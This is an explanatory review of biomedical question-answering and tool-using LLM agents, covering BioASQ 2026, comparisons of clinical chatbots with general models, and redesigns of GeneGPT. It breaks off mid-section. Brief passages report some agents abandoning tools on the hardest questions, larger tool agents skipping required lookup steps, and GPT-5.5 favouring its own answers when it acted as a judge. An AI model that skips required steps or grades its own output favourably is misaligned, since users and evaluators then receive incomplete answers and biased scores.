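A system has to find relevant studies and work out what they show together to answer a question like "Can tumor cells be reprogrammed into immune cells?", because no database field contains the answer. This question comes from BioASQ, a competition that has tested such systems since 2012. Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of BioASQ 2026* that 45 teams entered this year's question-answering task, which had 280 new questions.

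The task has three phases. In Phase A, systems search PubMed for relevant articles and passages. In Phase A+, they answer the questions using evidence they found themselves. In Phase B, experts supply relevant articles and passages, and the systems answer again. Comparing Phases A+ and B can help separate search failures from reading failures.

BioASQ also requires unusually exact citations. According to *Adaptive Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Question Answering* (2026), each passage must come with the article's identifier, the section, and the positions of its first and last characters. These details let a reader go straight to the cited words.

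Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B*, describe a system from the University of Aveiro that works in six steps:

1. A keyword search called BM25 finds the 100 articles that best match the question's words, with more weight on rare words.
2. A second search compares vectors, much as GeneAgent's similarity score does, and picks the 100 articles closest in meaning to the question.
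3. The system merges the two lists. One version gives the keyword score a weight of 0.6 and the meaning score a weight of 0.4.
4. Slower models called rerankers read the question together with each article and sort the articles again by relevance.
5. A version of Google's Gemma 4 that the team trained for this task picks out the most relevant passages from the titles and abstracts.
6. Several agents with different prompts draft answers from these passages and debate until they agree. In another version, a judge model chooses among independently written answers.

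The team trained 29 rerankers and combined the rankings of several of them with a method called reciprocal rank fusion. An article's score is:

score = Σ 1 / (60 + rank)

The sum runs over the rerankers, and 60 is a conventional constant that stops a single high rank from dominating. Suppose one reranker puts article A first and another puts it fifth, while both put article B second. Article A scores 1/61 + 1/65 = 0.0318 and article B scores 2/62 = 0.0323, so article B, which both ranked highly, ranks slightly ahead. The method uses only ranks, so the rerankers can score on different scales.

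An optional step is to have a language model write a plausible answer from memory, then search for articles that resemble it. This draft answer may be false, but its wording is often closer to a real abstract than the question's is. Because the draft is used as a search query, an error in it can misdirect the search but does not necessarily end up in the final answer.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tried Context-1, an agent that breaks a question into smaller searches, reads the results and discards irrelevant passages. *Retrieval Augmented Biomedical Question Answering with Weak Question Recovery and Neural Reranking* (2026) describes another system that monitors the quality of its searches, using signals such as how many articles it found and how much their wording overlaps with the question.

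The Aveiro system ranked fifth for finding articles in two of the four rounds of the 2026 competition. This ranking depends on how high systems place relevant articles in a list of at most ten, not on whether their final answers are correct. Automatic scores for written answers can also be misleading. In the 2025 competition, one of the team's systems did well on word overlap with the reference answers but poorly with human judges, and the reverse also happened.

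### Errors that remain with the right articles

A team led from Korea University competed in Phase B, so it did not have to search. *From Voting to Agent Collaboration* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's system, which combines several models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The system handles each type of question differently. For yes-or-no questions, it asks each model four times with the passages in different orders, because the order can change the answer. If any of the answers disagree, another agent sorts the evidence into positive, negative and uncertain before a final decision.

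| Type of answer | Measure | Average over four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Correct | 91.9% |
| A single name | First choice correct | 38.8% |
| A single name | Correct name among up to five choices | 55.9% |
| A list of names | F1, which combines completeness and correctness | 0.444 |

These averages use the best result on each measure among the team's submitted variants, so no single variant did this well overall. The system still put the correct name first in fewer than four out of ten cases. Some of the errors are only differences in wording, since the answer key may not include every valid synonym. Better search would not have fixed the errors, because the models already had the relevant passages, which experts had selected.

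Relevant passages can also introduce mistakes. For example, a BioASQ question might require a list of the signalling molecules that bind to EGFR, but a passage about EGFR may mention many other molecules. Roh and colleagues note that models may include related names that do not answer the question. Models may also miss a correct name that appears only once in a less prominent passage.

The researchers gave the models only the ten best passages for questions from the 2025 competition. On questions whose answer is a single name, the share with the correct name among the choices rose from 57.7% to 61.5% for GPT-5.4 and fell from 61.5% to 57.7% for GPT-5.2. The percentages imply only 26 such questions, so each change amounts to one question. Experts had already removed most irrelevant text, so this is also a weak test of the harm a bad web search could do.

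Changing how the models read the passages had a larger effect. GPT-5.2's F1 score on list questions rose from 0.408 to 0.556 when separate agents extracted the evidence, proposed names and checked them. On single-name questions, a similar approach reduced the share of correct first choices from 46.2% to 34.6%. The difference is three questions, so it may be chance, but it gives no reason to use several agents for a simple lookup.

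### General chatbots and clinical products

Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, found that general models were more reliable than OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two search-based chatbots sold specifically for doctors. These chatbots base their answers on medical articles, guidelines or expert summaries, which should make them more reliable than a general model. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version of the study in June 2026.

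The researchers, mostly from NYU Langone Health, compared the two clinical products with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They used 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, 500 health conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench, and 100 questions that NYU doctors had asked an internal version of GPT. According to Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, the clinical products did worse than the general models on all three tests.

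The lead on MedQA means little, since *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) reports that all the systems scored between 88% and 96%, with no statistically significant differences between the two groups. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that the best current model scores 94.7% on MedQA's licensing-exam questions, compared with 87% for human experts, which leaves retrieval little room to improve the score.

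The NYU questions are stronger evidence because they were not public, so the models could not have learned the answers from a published test. Twelve doctors rated the responses from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. Each response received ratings from three doctors. This part of the study also included Google's AI-generated search summaries. The journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) gives the average scores:

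| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All 12 doctors ranked the general models above the clinical products. But no system produced significantly more hallucinations or harmful content than the others, so the study does not show that the general models invented fewer facts. OpenEvidence scored only 2.84 for clarity, well below its overall average, so presentation accounts for part of the gap. The study compared finished products, which differ in much more than whether they retrieve text.

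OpenEvidence objected that the general models had probably seen the public questions in training, a concern the journal's reviewers had also raised. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the company asked the journal for a retraction and a public apology. The company also accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying they had wanted its API for a competing product and been refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, said the team stood by its results and had followed the disclosure rules. UpToDate criticised the small sample and the lack of a rigorous clinical standard for correct answers.

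Another objection is that the three general models also served as the judges on HealthBench, so their votes may have favoured answers like their own. The doctors' ratings avoid this problem, and one reviewer said these ratings should be the main evidence.

Two weeks after the *Nature Medicine* paper appeared, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. It compared OpenEvidence with three general models that had web search (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8). The study used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, and 149 doctors compared pairs of answers in their own specialties.

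The main measure was each system's share of wins minus its share of losses. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 percentage points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence's biggest lead was in source quality, at +38.8 points. However, the doctors in this main analysis saw the answers without their citations. They judged source quality from the guidelines and studies mentioned in the text, and could not check whether a citation supported the answer. The results were similar among doctors who did see the citations.

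OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the doctors, although none of the researchers worked for the company. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and only 1.2% completed the survey. About half of the respondents were registered users of OpenEvidence, but it still led in accuracy among non-users.

In both studies, the questions came from users of the kind of system that won. Oermann told Palmer that NYU doctors tended to ask their internal GPT short questions, while the OpenEvidence questions were much longer. The source of the questions cannot fully explain the results, because OpenEvidence also won on the HealthBench questions that Feng and colleagues used, by 14.1 points for accuracy. The graders may matter as much as the questions. When Feng and colleagues had language models judge the same pairs of answers, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings differed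 considerably from the doctors'.

The clinical products also made fewer severe errors in NOHARM, a safety test in which researchers from the ARISE network used real requests for specialist advice. Most of the severe errors were missing recommendations. Palmer reports severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases for four clinical products, including OpenEvidence, and in 8.9% to 24.6% for general models.

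A system's rank can change with the type of question, even within one test. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten systems on 1,536 Chinese-language questions. OpenEvidence came seventh on cases that stated the clinical question and first on laboratory reports, where the system had to identify the problem itself. Each of the ten systems correctly answered at least 97% of the questions about guideline recommendations.

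Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a medical research centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

### Real citations that do not support the claim

A citation makes an answer easier to check, but the cited paper may not support the answer. Jeong examined 4,863 citations by agents that could search PubMed, clinical trial registries and several databases. Only 0.7% of the citations did not lead to a real paper. Of the rest, 15.9% pointed to a paper that did not support the claim.

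In one case, an agent wrote that mRNA vaccines remained about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19. The figure was roughly right and the agent named the correct trial, but the identifier it gave belonged to an eye study that did not mention vaccines. Software that only checks whether a cited paper exists would have accepted the reference.

The share of wrong papers was 15.9% when one language model judged whether each paper supported its claim, and 10.6% when a model from a different family did. Human experts have not yet checked these judgements. Both estimates are many times higher than the share of citations that failed to lead to a paper.

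The ten systems showed a related weakness on the laboratory cases that Zhao, Yang and colleagues wrote. To earn points for matching evidence, an answer had to state the medical rule that applied and name a source for it. The systems earned an average of 16.5% of these points, compared with 36.6% for applying the evidence to the patient. The best score for matching evidence was 34.4%, from Baichuan-M4, a Chinese medical model. A system can therefore apply a rule correctly without giving the doctor enough information to verify it.

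Agents with access to search also do not always use it well. Jeong's questions concern problems that researchers have not yet solved, so a good answer has to report the available evidence and acknowledge what remains unknown. Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 passed between 29% and 60% of a subset of questions that three open models had all failed. Some agents stopped using their tools on the hardest questions, and blocking the tools completely barely changed the score of the model most prone to this.

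## Rebuilding GeneGPT after its model was withdrawn, 2025 to 2026

Nobody can now run GeneGPT as published, because OpenAI has withdrawn Codex and GPT-3.5-turbo-16k, the model behind the "turbo" version. The prompt and code are still public, so in 2025 and 2026 several groups tried them with newer models. Some models did about as well as Codex, and others failed almost completely. Three of the groups then redesigned the system and reported GeneTuring scores of 0.85, 0.93 and 0.98, which are not straightforward to compare with each other or with GeneGPT's 0.83.

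### The same prompt with newer models

Abedini and colleagues replaced the original model with GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap chat model from OpenAI, and kept GeneGPT's arrow as the signal for a request. They also tried GPT-4o-mini in a ReAct loop built with LangGraph, a software library for agents. The table compares both setups with the published scores of GeneGPT's turbo version on the nine GeneTuring tasks from 2023.

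| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo, arrow (published) | GPT-4o-mini, arrow | GPT-4o-mini, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official symbol for an alias | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Symbol for an Ensembl code | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Gene linked to an SNP | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Chromosome of a gene | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Chromosome of an SNP | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Genes linked to a disease | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
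| Does the gene code for a protein? | 0.96 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| DNA to human genome | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| DNA to species | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| **Average** | **0.78** | **0.67** | **0.78** |

The score for aligning DNA to the human genome fell the most, from 0.42 to 0.07. GPT-4o-mini often did not write its requests in the form that GeneGPT's program looks for, even after the researchers explicitly instructed it to. The program then had no request to send, and the system looped without reaching an answer. Codex continued the text in its prompt, so it copied the notation of the examples. Chat models are further trained to reply to users, and this training can override the examples. BLAST needs two requests in a row, which gives the model an extra chance to break the format and may explain why scores fell most on the alignment tasks.

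With ReAct, the same model averaged 0.78, so much of the loss came from the notation rather than a lack of ability. Most of the remaining errors came from facts missing from NCBI and from long replies that made the model lose track of the question. GPT-4o-mini also tended to answer in several sentences, so the researchers often had to pick out the answer by hand before scoring it.

Chen and colleagues used open models, which no company can withdraw from people who have downloaded them. On the first ten questions of each task, Qwen2.5 72B averaged 0.89, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B 0.32 and Llama 3.1 70B 0.19. The original GeneGPT, which used Codex, had scored 0.84 on the same questions. Qwen2.5 72B's lead over it amounts to four or five questions out of 90, too few to mean much. The gap between Qwen2.5 72B and Llama, which are about the same size, is far too big to be chance.

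Llama failed on different tasks from GPT-4o-mini. It scored 0.80 on matching DNA to a species but zero on three simple lookups. Qwen2.5-Coder could write the web addresses but mostly failed to find the answers in NCBI's replies. Its failure is more surprising than Llama's because Jin and colleagues had chosen Codex partly for its training on code.

Some errors came from the prompt. For a question about the gene RGS16, Qwen2.5 left out `sort=relevance`, so the right record ranked too low to be among the few results NCBI returned. Chen and colleagues added this setting to the documentation, along with the setting for JSON output. JSON is more compact than NCBI's default format, using 5,659 tokens instead of 6,820 for one gene summary. They also specified how to write requests and answers. With the revised prompt, Qwen2.5 32B and 72B both averaged 0.838 on all 450 questions.

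The smaller of the two models, however, needed the full prompt. With only the slim prompt's two demonstrations, the 72B model scored 0.813 and the 32B model scored 0.467, including zero on Ensembl codes. The slim prompt leaves much for a model to infer, and Codex's success with it evidently does not extend to every model.

*Nano Bio-Agents (NBA)* (Hong and Trejo Banos, 2025) reports a similar pattern across many more models. GeneGPT's original method still worked well with the large commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but results were erratic with smaller models, which produced faulty URLs or misinterpreted the API responses. *Federated knowledge retrieval elevates large language model performance on biomedical benchmarks* (2026) describes a rerun of GeneGPT on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with a limit of 100,000 tokens, compared with about 8,000 for Codex.

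### OpenBioLLM: dividing the work between agents

In GeneGPT, one model plans the lookups, writes the requests, reads the replies and answers, and every reply stays in its input. Chen and colleagues' redesign, OpenBioLLM, divides this work between several agents, all of them versions of Qwen2.5:

1. A router reads the question and chooses a tool agent. It declines questions that have nothing to do with biology.
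2. The tool agent makes the calls. There is one agent for E-utilities, one for BLAST and one for Google search.
3. An evaluator decides whether the results are enough to answer the question and writes down its reason. If they are not, the question goes back to the router.
4. A generator writes the answer. Its instructions are to cite specific facts and to admit when information is missing.

For a question about the function of the gene linked to an SNP, the router would first select the E-utilities agent, which would fetch the SNP's record and find the gene's name. The evaluator should detect that the function is still missing. The router would then select the same agent again to fetch the gene's record, and the generator would write the answer from that record.

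The tool agents have less freedom than Codex had. The E-utilities agent lists the settings for a request instead of writing the web address, and ordinary code adds `sort=relevance` and the JSON setting every time, so the agent can't omit them. The code also skips requests that the agent has already made. For BLAST, the program submits the sequence, waits about ten seconds and checks for the result up to three times.

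Chen and colleagues tried four combinations of model sizes. The last three columns show the GeneHop tasks, which need several linked lookups.

| Router, evaluator and generator | Tool agents | GeneTuring average | Function of an SNP's gene | Locations of disease genes | Gene names from DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 7B | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| 14B | 14B | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
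| 32B | 14B | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 32B | 32B | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

The paper's summary gives a GeneTuring score of 0.849, from the version with 14B models throughout, and a GeneHop score of 0.830, from the version with 32B controllers and 14B tool agents. Using different versions makes little practical difference, since the second scored 0.844 on GeneTuring.

Dividing the work improved the GeneTuring score only a little. A single Qwen2.5 72B with the repaired prompt scored 0.838, about five questions out of 450 below the system that divided the work. The gain is clearer on GeneHop, where the single 72B model averaged 0.73. The gene-function scores should be read with caution because Qwen2.5 32B graded those answers and may rate text from Qwen models too highly. Chen and colleagues found that its grades matched human ones on GeneGPT's old answers, but Codex had written those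 answers, so the check could not reveal a bias towards Qwen's.

OpenBioLLM is also faster than a single model doing everything. According to the project's web page, *OpenBioLLM*, the average time fell from 48.5 to 23.9 seconds on GeneTuring and from 92.4 to 55.0 seconds on GeneHop. Each agent reads a shorter prompt, which saves more time than the extra steps add.

The router seems to work. In the version with 32B controllers and 14B tool agents, Chen and colleagues found only one error caused by choosing the wrong API, compared with 19 for GeneGPT. Wrong settings were still common on GeneHop, with 15 cases on gene function alone. Web search did little to fill the gaps in NCBI's data, partly because a Google search for a random stretch of DNA finds almost nothing.

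### When larger tool agents take shortcuts

Replacing the 14B tool agents with 32B ones raised the score on the GeneHop task of finding gene names from DNA but lowered the scores on the other two GeneHop tasks. Chen and colleagues read the outputs and found that the larger agents were skipping steps.

To locate the genes behind a disease, an agent should find the disease in OMIM, identify its genes, and look up each gene's location. The 14B agents followed all three steps, but the 32B agents often requested a summary of the disease from OMIM and tried to read the genes and their locations from that.

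In Jin and colleagues' prompt, an OMIM search for Meesmann corneal dystrophy returns two records for the disease, at 17q21.2 and 12q13.13, and one for a different corneal dystrophy, at Xp22.3. An agent would miss a location if it read only the first Meesmann record, and would include a wrong one if it copied all three. Looking up the genes KRT12 and KRT3 separately avoids both mistakes.

Something similar happened with questions about gene function. An SNP's record includes the gene's name but little about what the gene does. The 32B agents often stopped at that record, and the system gave a vague answer that earned only partial marks. The 14B agents could not find an answer in the SNP record, so they went on to the gene's record, which had one.

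Chen and colleagues describe the larger agents as "too smart for their own good". The drop on disease genes, from 0.79 to 0.69, equals about five questions out of 50. That alone could be chance, but the outputs show the same pattern. Size alone does not explain the drop, because when single models did the whole job, the 72B model scored 0.54 on disease genes and the 32B model scored 0.17.

Shortcuts can also be harmless. Codex skipped a search when the SNP record already gave the gene's record number, but it still fetched the gene's record. The problem in OpenBioLLM was that it skipped a source the answer depended on. The evaluator should have caught this, but it let the incomplete results through. A fixed rule that every gene-function answer requires a gene record would have been more reliable.

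### GenomAgent: several databases at once

In GenomAgent, Abedini and colleagues' own redesign, one agent identifies the type of question. Another, the "MCP Agent", then sends requests at the same time to NCBI, HGNC (which sets the official symbols of human genes) and the genome browser of the University of California, Santa Cruz (UCSC). In their paper, MCP stands for Multi-source Coordination Protocol, not Model Context Protocol.

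GenomAgent gives short JSON replies no special treatment, but if a JSON reply is too long, an agent first summarises its structure. If the reply is a web page, one agent writes a small program to extract the relevant part and another runs it. GenomAgent saves the program to reuse on pages of the same kind. A final agent compares what the sources returned and writes the answer.

This deals with two of the problems from the replication. The model no longer has to read a whole BLAST page, so it is less likely to lose track of the question. And if NCBI has no record of a gene, another database may have one.

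GenomAgent averaged 0.93 on the nine tasks, compared with 0.83 for the slim version of GeneGPT. The reported cost for all 450 questions was $2.11, compared with $10.06 for GeneGPT. The $10.06 figure is doubtful because the costs that Abedini and colleagues list for GeneGPT's four question categories add up to $7.56, which would make the saving 72% instead of 79%. They calculated costs from token counts and model prices, so a cheaper model would also lower the cost regardless of the system's design.

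GenomAgent's developers did not test it with any of its parts removed. The improvement could come from the extra databases, the extraction programs, a better model or the new scoring, and they acknowledge that they cannot attribute it to particular design choices.

### Nano Bio-Agents: fixed plans

Hong and Trejo Banos wanted to know whether small models, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, could do the same work. A hospital or university can run such a model on its own computers, which is cheaper and keeps genetic data on site. The model has much less to do in their system, Nano Bio-Agents, than in GeneGPT or OpenBioLLM, because a developer has already written a plan for each type of question.

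Suppose a user asks which chromosome the SNP rs427884 is on. The model classifies this as an SNP-location question, and the program retrieves the plan for that type. The model extracts the SNP's number from the question, and a coded function builds the request and sends it to NCBI. The model then reads the chromosome from the reply and puts the answer in the right format. The model never chooses a database, writes a web address or decides what to do next.

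The researchers tested 50 models on GeneTuring. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a fairly small commercial model, scored highest at 98.3%. Of the 11 models with 7 to 10 billion parameters, nine scored above 90% and the other two scored 88.5% and 89.8%. Performance fell sharply below about 3 billion parameters. A 2B version of Google's Gemma scored 68.5%, and a 1B version scored 39.1%.

Several of these models had also taken part in the GeneGPT replications.

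| Model | With GeneGPT's method | With fixed plans |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Could not do the tasks | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.32 (ten questions per task) | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.89 (ten questions per task) | 0.98 |

The comparison somewhat favours the fixed plans, because Hong and Trejo Banos changed the scoring in ways that raise the average. The biggest change affects one of the nine tasks and can add only about 0.06 to the average, far too little to explain the results for the first three models. These models could evidently do each small step well enough, but failed when a single prompt required all the steps at once.

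Hong and Trejo Banos also point out that they designed their system for small models but used GeneGPT's prompt unchanged. Chen and colleagues' experience suggests that repairing the prompt would have narrowed the gap.

### Do the scores compare?

The next table compares GeneGPT's slim version with the three redesigns. The OpenBioLLM column is for the version that uses 14B models throughout, and the last column corresponds to Nano Bio-Agents' best overall result. The task scores for GenomAgent and Nano Bio-Agents come from a comparison by Abdelsalam and colleagues.

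| Task | GeneGPT | OpenBioLLM | GenomAgent | Nano Bio-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official symbol for an alias | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Symbol for an Ensembl code | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gene linked to an SNP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chromosome of a gene | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Chromosome of an SNP | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Genes linked to a disease | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
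| Does the gene code for a protein? | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DNA to human genome | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| DNA to species | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| **Average** | **0.83** | **0.85** | **0.93** | **0.98** |
| **Average without DNA to human genome** | **0.88** | **0.90** | **0.94** | **0.99** |

Four of the nine tasks were already solved or nearly solved in 2023, so they show little difference between the systems. About three-quarters of GenomAgent's lead over GeneGPT comes from two tasks, identifying the chromosome a gene is on and aligning human DNA.

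The alignment scores are the least comparable because the groups used different scoring rules. Under Jin and colleagues' rule, nearly every answer earned half a point because it named the right chromosome but gave a position from a different version of the genome. OpenBioLLM was scored by the same rule and has the same ceiling.

Hong and Trejo Banos considered this ceiling artificial. They chose a reference genome, computed new positions and used those as the correct answers, which made full marks possible. They also corrected some other answers, such as by accepting PTRH1 as an official symbol for the alias PTH1. They excluded 2% of the questions, or about nine, because they could not resolve the disagreements. One of the faulty questions used an Ensembl code that does not exist.

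These corrections are reasonable, and the researchers applied them to every method they tested themselves. But GeneGPT's published score of 0.83 is based on the old answers, so part of the gap between 0.83 and 0.98 comes from the corrected answer key.

To score GenomAgent, Abedini and colleagues introduced a more detailed partial score, which measures how similar the start and end positions are to the correct ones. They state that they applied it to GeneGPT as well. Yet their figures for GeneGPT's full and slim versions match Jin and colleagues' in every category, including 0.66 for the slim version on sequence alignment. A new rule for partial credit should have changed at least some of GeneGPT's 42 half points. It may have changed none, but it seems more likely that the GeneGPT figures come from the old rule and the GenomAgent figures from the new one.

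Leaving out human DNA alignment removes the problem. The systems still rank in the same order, but GenomAgent's lead over GeneGPT shrinks by about a third.

Scores on the 2025 GeneTuring set belong in a separate table because its questions are different and Shang and colleagues score its alignment task on the chromosome alone. Abdelsalam and colleagues list scores from both sets for identifying a gene's chromosome: 1.00 for Nano Bio-Agents, 0.96 for GenomAgent, 0.66 for GeneGPT, and 0.36 for both SeqSnap and their own system, GeneGenie. The last two scores are from the 2025 set, so they do not show that the newest systems are the worst at finding genes.

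### Were 17 questions really unanswerable?

GeneGPT got 17 of the 50 questions about a gene's chromosome wrong, and Jin and colleagues classed all 17 as unanswerable. OpenBioLLM also made 17 errors on this task, and Chen and colleagues attributed them all to missing information. But GenomAgent answered 48 of the 50 correctly, so a program could find the answers to at least 15 of the 17 questions that each of the other systems missed.

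The extra databases are the obvious explanation. Shang and colleagues took the gene-location questions in the 2025 set from GENCODE, a catalogue of human genes, and the 2023 questions probably came from the same source. GENCODE includes many obscure genes that are missing from NCBI's gene database. UCSC's genome browser displays GENCODE's genes, so GenomAgent could search nearly the same data that the answers came from. This makes the test easier, but users would also want the system to search that data.

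The query may be part of the problem. For example, GeneGPT searched for AC093802.1 only in the gene database. The name has the form of a code for a sequenced piece of human DNA, and NCBI keeps those sequences in a different database, where records normally give the chromosome. A search there might have answered the question.

Two other results support the same conclusion. Qwen2.5 72B, working alone with the repaired prompt and NCBI's databases, answered 36 of the questions, three more than GeneGPT's slim version. Nano Bio-Agents reached 1.00 with a system that, as Hong and Trejo Banos describe it, also looks up genes through NCBI. Neither result is conclusive, because a few of Qwen's answers could have been lucky guesses, and Hong and Trejo Banos had corrected or excluded some questions.

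The word "unanswerable" was therefore too strong, because most of these questions were unanswerable only when a system was limited to one database and one kind of search. When a search returns nothing, it makes sense for the system to try another source before abstaining.

### Public answers

Shang and colleagues have put all 1,600 questions of the 2025 set on GitHub, with the correct answers and the models' responses. The 2023 questions and answers are also there, as part of GeneGPT's code, and OpenBioLLM's code repository includes copies of both GeneTuring and GeneHop. Making this material public lets other groups check the results, but a model could have seen the answers in training or could find them during the test.

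Models show little sign so far of having memorised the answers. Hong and Trejo Banos found that every model they tested without tools scored below 39%, the score of their weakest agent. Abdelsalam and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of six models without tools, got only 253 of the 1,600 questions in the 2025 set exactly right. Newer models may have memorised more of the answers.

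A more immediate risk is that a model finds the answers online. In the test without tools, Hong and Trejo Banos had to tell the models not to search the web, because a search could lead straight to the GitHub files. OpenBioLLM has a Google search agent, so it could also have found them. It probably did not, since its score on questions about which chromosome a gene is on stayed at 0.66.

The developers' knowledge of the test probably matters more. Chen and colleagues studied errors on the first ten of each task's 50 questions, repaired the prompt, and then tested it on all 50. Hong and Trejo Banos wrote plans for the nine types of question in the test. This is a normal way to build software, but the scores therefore measure how well each system handles kinds of question its developers had already seen. New questions from the same databases would rule out memorised answers, but not plans written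 to fit the test's question types.

### Fixed plans or a free choice of tools

Nano Bio-Agents can also answer questions without a language model. The program converts the user's question into a vector and compares it with stored questions. If one is similar enough, the program uses it to identify the type of question. It then extracts the gene, SNP or DNA sequence, builds the request and returns the result from NCBI. This works for all nine GeneTuring tasks, as long as the wording matches a stored question exactly or very closely.

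Hong and Trejo Banos used this mode to check the stored answers. That is a sensible test of an answer key, but it makes the 98% less impressive. The stored answers now match what the researchers' own code retrieves from NCBI, and the version with a language model sends its requests through similar code. Its score therefore partly measures how rarely the model introduces errors into lookups that ordinary software can do by itself.

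The code-only mode also shows that little of GeneTuring tests language understanding. Every SNP question has the same wording apart from the number. A language model becomes useful when people ask in their own words, leave out details or combine several questions, and none of the nine tasks tests this.

A fixed order of steps does not guarantee good results either. GeneGenie always follows the same five stages, although a model chooses the tools at the start. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best model, it answered 1,158 of the 1,600 questions in the 2025 set, or 72%. It did very well on SNPs but scored only 3% on the yes-or-no question of whether a gene codes for a protein. Abdelsalam and colleagues blame ambiguous database entries and weak prompts. A score so far below chance suggests that many answers also failed to match the answer key's format, which records "no" as "NA".

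Other errors in GeneGenie came from the lack of checks between stages. If the model extracts the wrong gene name at the start, every later stage works on the wrong gene. On alias questions, the model sometimes repeated a symbol from the question even though the tool had returned the official one.

OpenBioLLM is the only one of the three redesigns with published results on GeneHop, which requires a system to link lookups. Nano Bio-Agents would need a new plan for each kind of chain. Adding a plan is not difficult. Hong and Trejo Banos wrote three that combine NCBI with AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model that predicts how changes in DNA affect gene activity. One plan looks up an SNP's position, then uses AlphaGenome to predict how the variant affects splicing, a step in how cells process a gene's message. But they had no benchmark for checking the predictions. They also warn that choosing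 the right plan will become harder as the number of plans grows, and that small models may no longer be enough.

A fixed plan is safer for a laboratory that looks up thousands of SNPs, because the software makes the same call every time and the model has few chances to introduce errors. A fixed plan is less useful for a researcher whose next question depends on the last answer. Abedini and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, with a simple system for routine lookups and several cooperating agents for complex questions, but they leave this for future work.

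## From a few hand-written calls to large tool collections, 2025 to 2026

GeneGPT used two APIs, and four worked examples were enough to teach Codex to call them. Newer tool collections are far too big to teach this way. ToolUniverse, a free collection of scientific tools from a group at Harvard Medical School, had more than 2,700 by July 2026. An agent with so many tools needs a standard description of each and a way to find the right one. It also has to determine when to use a tool, and some researchers have tried to train models to do this.

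### Describing a tool to a model

GeneGPT's model wrote whole web addresses. Most current systems use structured function calling, in which the model receives a definition of each tool and outputs the tool's name and its input values. Software checks the values and builds the request.

*ToolUniverse* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines each tool with a name, a description in ordinary language, a list of inputs and the form of the result. Each input has a name, a description and a data type, and is either required or optional. Here is a simplified definition in this format for an Ensembl tool that finds linked variants, which are genetic variants that people or animals tend to inherit together.

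```
{
  "name": "get_ld_region",
  "description": "Find linked pairs of variants in a region",
  "parameters": {
    "species":         {"type": "string", "required": true,
                        "description": "Scientific name"},
    "region":          {"type": "string", "required": true,
                        "description": "chromosome:start-end"},
    "population_name": {"type": "string", "required": true,
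                        "description": "Name used by Ensembl"},
    "d_prime":         {"type": "number", "required": false,
                        "description": "Minimum linkage, 0 to 1"}
  },
  "returns": "List of variant pairs with linkage values"
}
```

Suppose a user asks which variants in one stretch of chromosome 29 are strongly linked in the "NextGen" goats. A valid call is:

```
{
  "name": "get_ld_region",
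  "arguments": {
    "region": "29:707234-757234",
    "d_prime": 0.8,
    "species": "capra_hircus",
    "population_name": "NextGen:All"
  }
}
```

The question and the values come from Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *BioTool*. A small model they trained made this call, and Ensembl returned a list of variant pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 entered "goat" and "NextGen" instead, and Ensembl could not find a species called goat.

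A check of data types would accept both calls, because "goat" is text and the tool takes text. A stricter definition could list every permitted species, so that software would reject "goat" before sending the request. But the call would still pass if the model entered the scientific name for sheep. Clinical calculators have the same weakness when a model enters pounds as kilograms.

### Finding one tool among thousands

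The definition above takes very roughly 200 tokens, so 2,700 definitions of that length would fill about 540,000 tokens before the user had asked anything. An agent with a large collection therefore starts with a search tool. The agent describes what it needs, receives a shortlist of definitions, and chooses from those.

ToolUniverse has three search methods:

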